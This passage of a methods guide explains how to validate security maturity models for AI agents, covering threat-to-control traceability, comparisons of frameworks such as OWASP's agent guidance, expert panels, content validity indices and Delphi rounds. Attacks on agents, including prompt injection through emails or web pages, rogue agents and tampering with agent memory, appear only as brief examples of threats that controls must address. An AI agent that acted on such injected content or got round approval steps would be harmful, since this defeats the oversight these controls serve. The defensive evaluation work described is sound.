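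The threat list needs the same scrutiny. Mok and colleagues follow OWASP's official mapping to match its ten risks for agents with a longer OWASP list of 17 threats, but their table omits the ninth threat, identity spoofing. AI-ZTMM does have controls for authenticating agents, so the gap is probably in the table, not the model. Counting orphans among the ten risks could not have revealed this gap.

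A complete chain shows that a model is consistent with its own threat list, but not that the list is right. In the invented matrix, the developer can close the gap by deleting the row about memory. Every remaining threat then has a control, but the email agent is as easy to fool as before. AI-ZTMM's result is also expected, since Mok and colleagues started from the threats and worked towards the controls. An orphan would have meant a mistake along the way. The check usefully confirms that they made no such mistake, but it provides little evidence about attacks that OWASP left out.

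Developers can also trace controls to something other than threats. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) links more than twenty controls for company agents to ideas from older sciences, such as trimming an agent's context to anti-windup compensation in control engineering. These links give a reason for each control, but a validator would still need to ask which attack the control makes harder.

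### Published rules as a checklist

By 2009, developers had produced more than a hundred maturity models for IT management alone. In *Developing Maturity Models for IT Management*, Becker, Knackstedt and Pöppelbuß (2009) considered the way people built these models somewhat arbitrary and the methods incompletely documented. They proposed requirements for the development process, checked a few well-documented models against them, and used the results to create a step-by-step procedure for designing and evaluating a model.

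Becker and colleagues' rules cover how a maturity model is developed. *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?* (Pöppelbuß and Röglinger, 2011) adds a checklist of design principles for the finished model, in three groups. Basic principles apply to every model. Descriptive principles also apply if people will use the model to measure where they stand, and prescriptive principles are added if the model is also meant to guide improvement. The table condenses the checklist and applies it to AI-ZTMM.

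| Group | What to look for | AI-ZTMM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Purpose, users, and what the model rates | Organisations assess their own control over agents |
| Basic | Differences from related models | Its developers compare it with five kinds of earlier work |
| Basic | How the developers designed it, and how far anyone has tested it | They describe the design and say that it has had no validation in an organisation |
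| Basic | Definitions of maturity, the levels and the path between them | Four defined levels for each pillar |
| Descriptive | Criteria that different assessors can verify and agree on | Written criteria, but each organisation decides what terms like "real time" mean |
| Descriptive | An assessment procedure, with advice on judging and adapting the criteria | An outline; the organisation chooses the scope and the evidence |
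| Prescriptive | Improvement measures for each level | The profile shows where controls lag |
| Prescriptive | A method for choosing among improvements | The organisation sets its own priorities |

AI-ZTMM does well on the basic principles but less well on the later ones. AgentStripes goes further on one prescriptive point, because Naik and colleagues attach an improvement measure to each of its 40 controls.

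Pöppelbuß and Röglinger don't expect every model to meet every principle. They also left out principles for comparing organisations, because these comparisons depend on things a developer can only partly influence, such as wide adoption and enough data. A model could therefore meet every principle and still be a poor basis for ranking organisations.

The checklist mostly covers what a model contains, not whether that content is correct. A developer can define four levels clearly and still put them in the wrong order. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger list the old complaints that maturity models oversimplify, lack empirical support and ignore other, equally good paths. Their principles make such faults easier to see because a developer has to state the path and how far anyone has tested it.

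### What happened when reviewers applied the rules

The rules have had some use outside AI. *Maturity models in business process management* (Röglinger, Pöppelbuß and Becker, 2012) reviewed ten models of how companies manage their processes. The models covered the basic principles adequately, but users in industry still needed ready-to-use, adaptable tools for assessment and improvement.

In a security example, *Maturity²* (Wolf, Schröder and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed maturity models for crypto agility, the ability to replace encryption methods with little effort. The US standards institute NIST had pointed to four such models in a white paper. Wolf and colleagues assessed the three from industry, written by a financial-sector group (FS-ISAC), a telecoms alliance (ATIS) and the consultancy Deloitte, and combined the results with an earlier evaluation of the fourth, an academic model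 called CAMM. Two researchers discussed each principle together and marked it as met, partly met or not met.

The results on the basic principles varied, mostly in line with each model's purpose. None of the three industry documents described how its developers had designed or validated it.

The models did much worse on the descriptive principles. Checking four models against five principles gave 20 verdicts, of which none was "met", 6 were "partly met" and 14 were "not met". For example, Deloitte's document requires "adequate resources" without saying what is adequate or what would prove it. ATIS did best because it has 23 metrics that are supposed to produce a score from 1 to 10, but only 5 have an explicit rule for setting that score. Another 8 need an expert's rating with no guide to the scores, and 10 produce a raw number with no rule for converting it to a score. One of these 10 is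 the time needed to introduce a new algorithm, where a 1 means "a very long time" and a 10 means "short", so two assessors who both measured nine months could give it a 3 and a 7.

All four models failed every prescriptive principle. This result is harsh for CAMM, because the earlier evaluation judged those principles not applicable to it, but Wolf and colleagues recorded them as not met to compare all four models.

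The review also found an error of the kind a traceability check is meant to catch. FS-ISAC adopted CAMM's five levels and their requirements, but one requirement, on excluding outdated algorithms, appears only in its level's heading and not in the list below it.

The researchers reached their verdicts by discussion, so there is no figure for how often two people working separately would have agreed. None of the three industry documents is presented as a formal maturity model, and ATIS doesn't define levels, so it doesn't meet Becker and colleagues' definition. Anyone can still check the count of 5 usable rules in 23 metrics against the document.

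Wolf and colleagues decided not to test the models in practice because they argued that vague criteria would yield only subjective results. An earlier case study of CAMM had found the same ambiguities as the desk review. That is a good reason to fix unclear criteria before asking a company to spend weeks on a pilot.

### How to map one framework onto another

Comparing a model with other frameworks can reveal controls that its developers forgot. The comparison needs a shared list of threats and a rule for deciding when a framework covers a threat.

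The validator should first check that the frameworks rate the same kind of thing. For example, a scheme for code repositories will lack controls on staff training, which is not a flaw.

Next, they choose a threat list and version. OWASP's longer list of agent threats had 15 entries in version 1.0, while Mok and colleagues worked with 17. A framework that addresses 12 of these threats covers 80% of the older list and 71% of the newer one.

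Then they define the scores and have two people apply them separately, noting the passage that supports each score. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives a careful, small example, mapping a set of test attacks onto 25 OWASP categories. The set represents 11 categories, partly covers 3 and leaves out 11. Coverage is therefore 44% if partial matches count for nothing and 56% if they count in full, so it is best to report the three numbers separately. A category counts as represented if the set contains at least one attack of that kind, so the set may still leave out many other attacks in that category.

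Whoever writes the list strongly influences which gaps appear. Telukunta and colleagues scored 22 tools for managing agents against the four layers of their own framework and found that none fully covered the second layer, which concerns the behaviour of groups of interacting agents. The market may really have this gap, but they defined the layer themselves, partly because they believed others neglect it, so an independent list would be a fairer test.

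### A ranking of 16 frameworks

The largest comparison of this kind, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026), scored 16 security and governance frameworks on 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. The scale had no 0, so a framework that ignored a threat still got 1.

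Coverage in this study is the share of threats with a score of at least 2. To rank the frameworks, Nguyen and colleagues combined the average score, at 60%, with coverage, at 40%. The average first has to be put on a scale from 0 to 1, and the published results fit this formula:

Composite = 0.6 × (average − 1) ÷ 2 + 0.4 × coverage

The work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the list of ten risks for agents, had the highest composite score. Its average was 1.798 and its coverage was 65.3%, so its composite was 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653, or about 0.50. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) came second, and ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for agents with matching defences, came third.

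| Framework | Threats scored 3 | Threats scored 2 | Coverage | Average | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 28 | 98 | 65.3% | 1.798 | 0.500 |
| CDAO toolkit | 9 | 111 | 62.2% | 1.668 | 0.449 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 6 | 114 | 62.2% | 1.653 | 0.445 |

Most of OWASP's coverage is moderate. It has a direct remedy for only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%), so "65.3% coverage" does not mean protection against two thirds of threats.

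### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

The 60 and 40 are not quite what they seem, because coverage also feeds into the average. A score of 2 adds half a point to the rescaled average and a score of 3 adds a full point. The rescaled average is therefore half the coverage plus half the share of threats scored 3, and the composite simplifies to:

Composite = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × share of threats scored 3

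OWASP scores highest on both parts, so it ranks first whatever their weights. The CDAO toolkit ranks second. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers only 52.8% of the threats but has direct remedies for 19 of them, against the toolkit's 9. It would overtake the toolkit if coverage counted for less than about 36% of the score. Someone who wants only specific instructions, not general advice, might well prefer that weighting.

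### Does it depend on the list?

The published averages allow a rough test. Over all 193 threats, OWASP scores 347 points and the CDAO toolkit 322. OWASP's whole lead comes from the 56 threats that Nguyen and colleagues assign to the design phase of a system, where it scores 115 to the toolkit's 88. On the other 137, the toolkit is ahead by 234 to 232.

OWASP would keep its lead even if the list changed considerably, for example if it had half as many design threats. But the two are almost level for a company that has already built its agents and only wants help running them. On the 109 threats that arise in operation, the toolkit scores 180 points and OWASP scores 179.

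The categories also differ in size, and each threat counts equally. Injection has 7 threats, while non-determinism, meaning that an agent may behave differently on the same input, has 34. The ranking therefore gives non-determinism almost five times the weight of injection, although nobody decided it was five times as dangerous. Injection may be the main worry for the company with the email agent, and on those 7 threats OWASP, the CDAO toolkit and MITRE ATLAS have the same average.

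The way the list was made raises a bigger doubt. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model read a long technical description of multi-agent systems and propose threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI did the first expert review, and the team grouped the threats under the 193 headings it scored.

The prompts told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, so as not to repeat what NIST publications covered. One of those publications, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is also among the 16 frameworks ranked, with 48.7% coverage. A list of threats that leaves out those a framework already covers will understate that framework's coverage. This doesn't matter for deciding what NIST should add, which was the occasion for the study, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to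 which framework a company should adopt.

A few of the 193 items are odd in themselves. Five scored no higher than 1 under any framework, and Nguyen and colleagues call these the frontier where new work is most urgent. But one of the five is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that is hard to imagine a specific remedy for.

So the result supports only the modest conclusion that OWASP's material is a good place to look for guidance on designing multi-agent systems. A stronger conclusion would require repeating the scoring on a list from a different source, ideally one built from real incidents.

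### When frameworks agree because they share a source

Developers sometimes point out that other frameworks require the same controls. This is good evidence only if the controls were chosen independently, and in this field they often weren't.

AI-ZTMM's threats come from OWASP, so finding an AI-ZTMM control in OWASP's guidance does little to validate it. Similarly, FS-ISAC and CAMM agree on the levels of crypto agility because FS-ISAC copied them from CAMM. Wolf and colleagues found that FS-ISAC had also copied CAMM's unverifiable criteria.

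Frameworks that share a source can also share its gaps. One of the 16 frameworks in the multi-agent study is a US Defense Department guide to AI cybersecurity risks, which takes its threats from MITRE ATLAS. According to Nguyen and colleagues, that set of threats centres on attacks against older kinds of machine learning, and the guide has no applicable controls for prompt injection from web pages. If several frameworks had drawn on the same set, they would all omit this threat, and a reader might mistake the omission for a shared judgement that it doesn't matter.

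A validator can allow for this by recording the source of each control in each framework. Suppose six frameworks require approval before an agent sends money, and five of them cite OWASP as the reason. Together, the six count as only two sources for the requirement. If the requirement in the sixth came from an original investigation of a theft, that framework probably deserves more weight than the other five together.

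## Running an expert panel

Desk checks can only compare a maturity model with what people have already written down. Much practical knowledge about AI agents, such as how carefully a reviewer reads the two-hundredth approval request of the day, isn't in any framework yet, so developers also ask specialists. How useful their answers are depends largely on decisions the developer makes before the panel meets.

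### What to ask

A panel can judge whether each control is relevant to agent security, clearly worded, and assigned to the right maturity level. It can also identify missing controls.

*An Evaluation Template for Expert Review of Maturity Models* (Salah, Paige and Cairns, 2014) provides a ready-made form that covers all of this. Reviewers rate 14 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and then answer ten open questions, such as whether they would add or remove any practices. The form is a good starting point, but its statements are about the model as a whole. An expert who finds 37 of 40 controls relevant will probably agree that the practices are relevant, and the developer won't learn which three the expert found irrelevant.

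Asking about relevance, clarity and level separately for each control is better. For 40 controls that means 120 ratings, which is a lot but not unreasonable. Beecham, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Using an Expert Panel to Validate a Requirements Process Improvement Model*, sent their panel 85 questions that they expected to take about an hour. Their model grades how well companies work out what their software has to do. Twenty experts returned the form, and only 6 of the 1,700 answers were missing.

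### Whom to ask

The developer should define "expert" before recruiting, because a definition written afterwards will tend to fit whoever agreed to take part. *Using an Expert Panel to Validate the Malaysian SMEs-Software Process Improvement Model* (Almomani, Basri and colleagues, 2021) defined experts as people who had several years' experience of improving software processes, had attended a formal training workshop, or were responsible for software quality. This is a low bar, since one workshop would be enough, although all seven respondents had at least three years' experience.

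The developer of a maturity model for AI agents might require panelists to have six months of experience building, attacking, running or auditing agents that act in live systems. Ten years in network security would not be enough on its own. The panel also needs a mix of backgrounds, because each kind of specialist notices different faults.

| Background | What they can judge best | A question they might ask about the email agent |
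|---|---|---|
| Agent engineering | Whether anyone can build the control as described | Can software tell which replies contain customer data? |
| Attack testing | Whether the control would hinder an attacker | Could a hostile email get around the approval step? |
| Operations | Whether staff would keep the control switched on | Who approves replies at night? |
| Audit | What would prove that the control exists | Which record shows that a person approved this reply? |

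Two people from each background would make a panel of eight, and nobody would be the only voice for their field.

### The procedure

1. Freeze a version of the model. Write down the questions and the results that would count as failure.
2. Recruit people who meet the definition, and count those who decline or drop out. Beecham and colleagues invited 27 experts, of whom 23 accepted and 20 returned the form.
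3. Try the form on a few other people. In the trial run by Beecham and colleagues, some participants did not feel qualified to answer certain questions, so the team added background material.
4. Send the model, the threat list and all definitions ahead in one document. Beecham and colleagues put their extra definitions on a web page, and could not tell whether the experts who found the model unclear had ever opened it.
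5. Have each expert rate every control alone and in writing, with "no opinion" as an option.
6. Meet to discuss the controls with low or divided ratings.
7. Have everyone rate those controls again in private, and publish the ratings from before and after the discussion.
8. Log every proposed change, the reason for it and the decision, including proposals that the developer rejected.

Salah and colleagues also recommend recording changes and the reasons for them. A log entry might read: "Two operators said that reviewers approve replies without reading them on busy days, so we added a daily limit per reviewer to the approval control. An auditor also wanted a second reviewer, but we rejected this as too slow." A later reader can then reconsider the decision if the facts change. When the panel is testing a finished model, these changes go into the next version, and the results apply only to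 the version the experts rated.

### How AI-ZTMM's panel worked

The best-documented panel for an agent security model is the one Mok and colleagues ran for AI-ZTMM. Eleven information security experts met in person once a month from January to June 2026, for about two hours each time. Three were university professors, two worked at government-funded research institutes, five worked at quasi-governmental agencies, and one headed an AI security company. Mok and colleagues wanted academic knowledge of zero trust and AI, and the views of organisations that have to protect public infrastructure and businesses.

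The members received each new draft before the meeting and discussed it there. Mok and colleagues then revised it to reflect the points of general agreement. The panel also influenced the choice of threat list and helped decide where to put requirements that could belong to more than one pillar. For example, AI-ZTMM puts the approval of agent-written code under applications and the sandbox where the code runs under devices. Outside opinions are useful for boundaries like this because a single coder can easily mistake a personal habit for the natural way to sort requirements. Repeated meetings also let the members see whether a revision had dealt with their objections, which a single questionnaire would not have done.

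Twelve hours is not long, though, for a model with 41 controls and four levels each, as AI-ZTMM has. If the panel had discussed nothing else, it would have had about four and a half minutes for each of the 164 level descriptions. Members could read the drafts beforehand, but they can't have debated every description in the meetings.

The panel took no votes and gave no ratings, so nobody can tell whether all eleven members supported a particular control or only the six who spoke about it. Mok and colleagues also decided for themselves what counted as general agreement.

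### Why the same panel cannot test the model

In *A Review of Methods for Evaluation of Maturity Models for Process Improvement*, Li Helgesson, Höst and Weyns distinguish evaluation by a model's developers, evaluation by outside experts, and use in practice. Their definition of outside experts excludes anyone who helped develop the model. AI-ZTMM's panel members may have met this definition in January but no longer did by June.

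After six meetings, even honest panel members can no longer judge whether the model's wording would be clear to an assessor at another company. They have heard the developers explain what each sentence is supposed to mean, but the assessor will have only the text.

Panel members are badly placed to notice the consequences of their own compromises. The panel helped refine the rule that two High ratings make an action high-risk, yet read literally, the rule still classifies sending an email about opening hours as high-risk. A newcomer might well have found this problem in half an hour by trying the rule on twenty everyday actions.

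The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) rates evidence as "limited" when it comes only from formative evaluation, meaning evaluation that helps to shape the thing under study. That rating seems fair for the evidence from AI-ZTMM's panel. Naik and colleagues correctly list AI-ZTMM as "reviewed by experts", but the phrase would apply equally to a model whose reviewers saw only the finished version. Such a description should include whether the reviewers helped to write the model.

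### Older panels with set criteria

Some older panels judged a model against criteria that its developers had set beforehand. Beecham and colleagues set seven, including consistency, ease of use and ease of understanding. To guard against flattering answers, they had experts complete a written questionnaire individually and reversed the scales on some questions, so that anyone who always ticked the same end would contradict themselves. They also checked whether experts who disliked the Capability Maturity Model, on which the new model was based, rated the new one lower, and found that they did not on six of seven key questions.

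Only 5 of the 17 panel experts who gave an opinion thought the individual processes were easy to understand and unambiguous. The panel liked the overall framework, so a general question about quality would probably not have revealed this serious fault. Beecham and colleagues concluded that they had to improve the process definitions before going further.

Almomani and colleagues had seven respondents from five software companies evaluate the model on usefulness, verifiability and structure. Each respondent received training in the model, used it to assess their own company, and then filled in a form during an informal discussion with the researchers. The feedback was positive on all three criteria, and the respondents agreed with how the model distributed its factors across the levels.

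The respondents also asked for changes to how the factors were distributed across levels. The researchers moved "lack of culture change" from level 2 to level 4, and respondents suggested moving two other factors to a lower level. The structure can hardly have been right if one of its factors was two levels out of place. The respondents' approval probably meant that the model looked sensible overall, while their requests for changes showed what they thought once they considered a specific factor. Almomani and colleagues acknowledge possible bias in how they developed the model.

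A panel can also take one question at a time. Velásquez, Caro and Rodríguez, in a chapter of *Computer and Network Security* (Sen, 2020), describe a framework for choosing login methods, such as passwords combined with fingerprints. Five experts reviewed it in four sessions. The researchers presented the draft in the first. The experts then spent one session on the selection criteria, one on the settings in which people would use the framework, and one on its recommendations. They removed weak criteria and generalised others that were too specific. Separate sessions keep a long argument about one part from using up the time for the rest.

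The panel's weakness was that all five experts worked for the researchers' partner, a software company. Employees of that company had already answered survey questions used to build the framework, and its experts later provided recommendations that the researchers used to test the framework. The experts "generally" agreed with the recommendations, but that mostly shows that the framework matched one company's practices.

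### Two measures of relevance

Researchers who design questionnaires often summarise a panel's ratings with two simple measures, and both work for the controls in a maturity model. As *Assessment of content validity for a Neonatal Near miss Scale* explains, the content validity index uses a four-point scale: not relevant, somewhat relevant, quite relevant and highly relevant. A control's index is the share of experts who rate it quite or highly relevant.

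Lawshe's 1975 content validity ratio uses a stricter question, in which experts rate each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary.

Ratio = (number who say "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody calls the control essential, to +1, when everyone does. It is 0 when exactly half do.

Suppose 9 of 11 experts call the email agent's approval control both relevant and essential. The content validity index is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, and the content validity ratio is (9 − 5.5) ÷ 5.5, or 0.64.

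Both figures pass the usual cut-offs. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a 2026 study of a questionnaire for medical students, requires an index of at least 0.78 for panels of six or more and a ratio of at least 0.62 for a panel of ten. *Development and psychometric properties of a questionnaire* uses a minimum ratio of 0.56 for a panel of twelve. The minimum ratio for eleven experts is between 0.56 and 0.62.

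Eleven people are a small sample of the people who could have been on the panel. Beecham and colleagues use Wilson's formula to show how uncertain the panel's result is. In the formula, *p* is the share who say yes, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 9 of 11 experts rate a control relevant, the interval is 0.736 ± 0.213, or about 0.52 to 0.95. This result is compatible with nearly all experts finding the control relevant, or only about half.

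| Experts who say yes, of 11 | Index | Ratio | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

On a small panel, one expert's vote can change whether a control is kept, revised or removed. *Developing and validating key performance indicators*, a 2025 study of cancer screening, keeps items with an index above 0.79, revises those from 0.70 to 0.79, and removes those below 0.70. Under this rule, a panel of eleven keeps a control with nine votes, revises it with eight and removes it with seven. Even a unanimous panel of eleven couldn't show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of experts agree, because the confidence interval starts at 74%.

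The interval also assumes that the panel resembles a random sample of experts, which is rarely true. If the developer invited friends, the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows, and the formula can't correct for that.

Luck matters more when a model has many controls. If only 60% of all experts would call a control relevant, a random panel of eleven would still give it nine or more votes about 12% of the time. In a model with 40 such controls, about five would pass. The index is therefore safer as a way to find weak controls than as proof that the others are good.

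An average can hide weak controls. If 36 of 40 controls have an index of 1.00 and the other four have 0.45, the average is 0.95. The developer should publish the index for each control.

When the same experts say yes to both questions, as in the example, the ratio just restates the index on a different scale. The ratio is useful when the answers differ. All eleven experts might call an inventory of agents relevant while only five call it essential, which gives an index of 1.00 and a ratio of −0.09. In that case, the inventory belongs in the model but would make a poor gate.

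Neither measure can reveal a missing control, because experts rate only what is on the list. *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Preliminary Validation of the Italian Version* (2026) had 20 clinicians rate the 25 descriptors of a framework for children's listening skills, and added separate questions about how well each area was covered. A panel on agent security could go further and write down the controls it expects before seeing the maturity model's list.

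### A blind sorting task

Asking experts whether the levels are in the right order invites a polite yes. A sorting task makes them work out the order themselves. The developer removes the level names, shuffles the descriptions, and asks each expert to arrange them alone from least to most mature. Here are AI-ZTMM's four levels in shortened form:

- **A:** Policies control what agents do as they run, and the company has classified actions by risk.
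- **B:** Agents share service accounts with other software, and nobody audits their actions separately.
- **C:** The company controls agents from introduction to retirement and looks for rogue agents.
- **D:** Each agent has its own identifier, and the company keeps a list of the main tools it may use.

The model's order is B, D, A, C. Four descriptions can be arranged in 24 ways, so someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting it right. It is more informative to look at each pair of neighbouring levels. These results are invented:

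| Pair | Experts who agree with the model, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Traditional below Initial | 11 |
| Initial below Advanced | 10 |
| Advanced below Optimal | 6 |

Six of eleven is about what coin tosses would produce, so these experts could not tell Advanced from Optimal. The developer should ask them why, then either rewrite the two descriptions or merge the levels.

The wording of the level descriptions can reveal their order. AI-ZTMM's full descriptions mention "basic controls" for Initial and "continuous improvement" for Optimal. Anyone who has seen a maturity model before could put those in order without knowing anything about agents. The developer should remove such phrases, and can also give the ordering task to a few people from outside security. If they do as well as the experts, the order comes from the wording rather than the security content.

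A harder version tests individual controls. Experts receive the level definitions and a stack of cards, each with one practice, such as "software inspects what the agent writes to its memory", and assign each card to a level. This might have exposed the misplaced factors in the Malaysian model before anyone asked for general approval. Success in either task shows that experts share the developer's opinion about the order, but it doesn't measure security.

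### How panels fail, and how to notice

Junior members may defer to senior ones. AI-ZTMM's panel included two executive directors, a team lead, a senior researcher and a researcher, all from quasi-governmental agencies. Deference may not have been a problem there, but nobody can check without individual ratings. Ratings from before and after the discussion make it easy to see when members move towards a senior member's view. Suppose 5 of 11 experts call a control relevant beforehand, a director speaks in favour of it, and 10 call it relevant afterwards. The others probably learned something if the log shows that the director described an incident nobody else knew about, but they probably deferred if it shows no new reason. To reduce deference, the chair can ask junior members to speak first, or the developer can use the anonymous rounds of a Delphi study instead.

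Panels of acquaintances are harder to detect from the ratings, because friends can agree sincerely. The developer should publish how they found each member and whether they had worked together before. A few ratings from strangers make a useful comparison. If Velásquez and colleagues had included five people from other companies on their panel, a gap between the two groups' ratings would have shown how much the partner had shaped the framework.

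Near-uniform approval from a panel can mean that the model is excellent or that the experts would approve anything. A developer can tell the two apart by adding a few decoys, such as the annual AI innovation report from the earlier matrix, which addresses no threat. If nine of eleven experts call the report relevant, their approval of the other controls is weak evidence. The developer can also leave out an important control, such as the check on what agents store in memory, and see whether anyone asks for it. The developer should tell the experts about the decoys and the omission afterwards.

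A panel may also have no one who has worked with deployed agents. Mok and colleagues list their members' positions and types of employer, but these don't show who had run an agent in live use. An inexperienced panel tends to comment on passwords and network rules and says little about memory or tool calls. A "no opinion" option helps to reveal this inexperience if members are willing to use it. In the study by Beecham and colleagues, the four experts who did not know the Capability Maturity Model all chose "no opinion" when asked whether the new framework kept that model's concept.

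Each result should appear with the number of experts who gave an opinion. If seven of eleven experts have no opinion on a memory control and the other four call it relevant, its index is 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 1.00.

### What open discussion adds

Despite these risks, meetings are useful because ratings collected on forms don't show why the experts gave them. In the survey by Beecham and colleagues, 18 of 20 experts thought it appropriate to combine organisational and technical processes in one model, but only 11 of 20 agreed that each process in the model related to its subject. Most of the panel also leaned towards saying that the model had too many processes. The researchers suggested that it might really have too many, or that some were too minor to count as key processes, but they could not tell which from the answers. A short conversation with the experts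 might have settled the question.

Identical ratings can also have different causes. Suppose two experts rate the email agent's approval step as irrelevant. One has watched reviewers approve everything without reading it and wants a stronger control. The other assumes that the agent can only write drafts, so there is nothing to approve. Because the form records only two low scores, the developer can't tell that the first expert's rating requires redesigning the control and the second's requires correcting a misunderstanding.

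Discussion works best when the experts help resolve the disagreement. In *Development of the global climate crisis risk perception scale (GCCRP-S)* (2026), the research team instead discussed the items its experts had disagreed on and reached a consensus. This is quicker than involving the experts, but it returns the decision to the people who wrote the items.

Having panelists rate the controls privately beforehand also makes the meeting more efficient, because the ratings show where the panel disagrees. If 30 of 40 controls already have clear support, the panel can spend twelve minutes on each of the other ten in a two-hour meeting.

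## Running a Delphi study

Experts who give private ratings before a meeting still have to defend their views there in front of colleagues and sometimes superiors. A Delphi study replaces the meeting with successive anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. The developer of a maturity model can use the study to find out how far experts agree on which controls belong at which level.

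### Origins and features

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military questions. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as getting the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

A Delphi study differs from a meeting in four ways. The experts answer anonymously, so a director's opinion carries no more weight than a junior tester's. They answer in repeated rounds. The organisers control the feedback between rounds, usually sending statistics and unsigned reasons, so nobody can dominate by talking. They then summarise the answers statistically, for example with a median and a measure of spread, to show the experts' collective view and the extent of their disagreement.

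In a Delphi study, the panel members' answers are anonymous, but their names can be public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI in three rounds. Many of these experts are named as co-authors, but they gave their ratings anonymously.

The early RAND work also introduced a special role for outliers. In Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), experts had to defend or reconsider answers that fell outside the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that in most cases opinions started far apart and converged over the rounds. Since Delphi studies usually produce convergence, a validator should ask what caused it before treating it as evidence.

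### A procedure for assigning controls to levels

1. Before recruiting anyone, write down what counts as consensus, the maximum number of rounds, and what to do about experts who drop out.
2. Run an open round. Ask each expert which controls an organisation should have at each level, and why. Do not show them the draft model yet, or they will mostly comment on it.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing, and keep a record of which answers went into which control. Turn each control into a statement about its most frequently suggested level, such as "The email agent's approval step should be required from Initial upwards."
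4. Have the experts rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree) and give a reason.
5. Send each expert their own rating, the distribution of all ratings, and the reasons without names.
6. Have them rate the statements again. Anyone who stays outside the middle half of the previous ratings explains why in writing.
7. Stop when the rule from step 1 says so. Publish the results for every statement, including those that failed, and the number of experts who answered in each round.

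Testing only the most popular level in step 3 saves a lot of work. A model with 40 controls and three levels above the lowest would otherwise need 120 statements per round. If a statement fails, the next round can test the neighbouring level.

The open round takes the most effort from the organisers. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (Sherman, Herman and colleagues, 2020) reports that similar comments were hard to group and that processing them all took a lot of work. The grouping also gives the organisers considerable influence. If they merge "a person approves each reply" with "a person reviews a sample of replies each week", the experts will spend the remaining rounds rating a control that none of them proposed.

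### One control and twelve experts

Suppose 12 experts rate the statement about the approval step. The organisers have defined consensus as at least 75% of experts rating a statement 7 or higher and an interquartile range of at most 2.

| Rating round | Ratings, in order | 7 or more | Middle half | Interquartile range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5.5 to 8 | 2.5 | Fails |
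| Second | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6.5 to 8 | 1.5 | Passes |

The middle half of the ratings runs from the median of the lower six to the median of the upper six. In the first round, these are 5.5 and 8, so the range is 2.5 points wide. Some software calculates quartiles differently and would give 2.25. The verdict is the same here, but the choice of method could change a closer result, so the organisers should also fix the method in advance.

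The experts' written reasons help explain why ratings changed between rounds. The expert who gave a 3 might have written that a small company has nobody to approve replies at night, so staff would switch off the approval step. Another might have answered that only replies containing customer data need approval, and those can wait until morning. If several experts then raised their ratings and mentioned this answer, their new ratings reflect a better understanding of the control. The organisers should add the customer data condition to the statement, because the experts are now agreeing to something narrower than its original wording.

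With an 80% threshold, the same statement fails in both rounds, because it would need ten of the twelve votes and has nine. A 70% threshold gives the same result as 75%, because both require nine votes (eight of twelve is 67%).

Dropouts can also reverse the result. Suppose the three experts with the lowest ratings leave after the first round, and the other nine repeat their ratings. Seven of nine is 78%, and the interquartile range falls to 2, so the statement passes although nobody has changed their mind. Critics may well be the first to leave a study they think is going the wrong way. The organisers should therefore compare the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed.

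### Different rules, opposite verdicts

Some studies define consensus by the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean. In Yeoh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero trust cybersecurity*, experts rated how critical various factors were to adopting zero trust, on a scale from 1 to 5. A factor needed a mean of at least 3.5 and a standard deviation of at most 1.0. Two invented sets of twelve ratings show how much this differs from a percentage rule:

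| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Share rating it 4 or 5 | Rule based on the mean | 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 3s and three 5s | 3.50 | 0.90 | 25% | Passes | Fails |
| Eleven 5s and one 1 | 4.67 | 1.15 | 92% | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, the factor passes even though three quarters of the experts chose the middle of the scale. In the second, the factor fails because one expert dissented, although everyone else gave it the top mark. Anyone who reads that a control "reached consensus" therefore needs to know the rule, and preferably to see the ratings.

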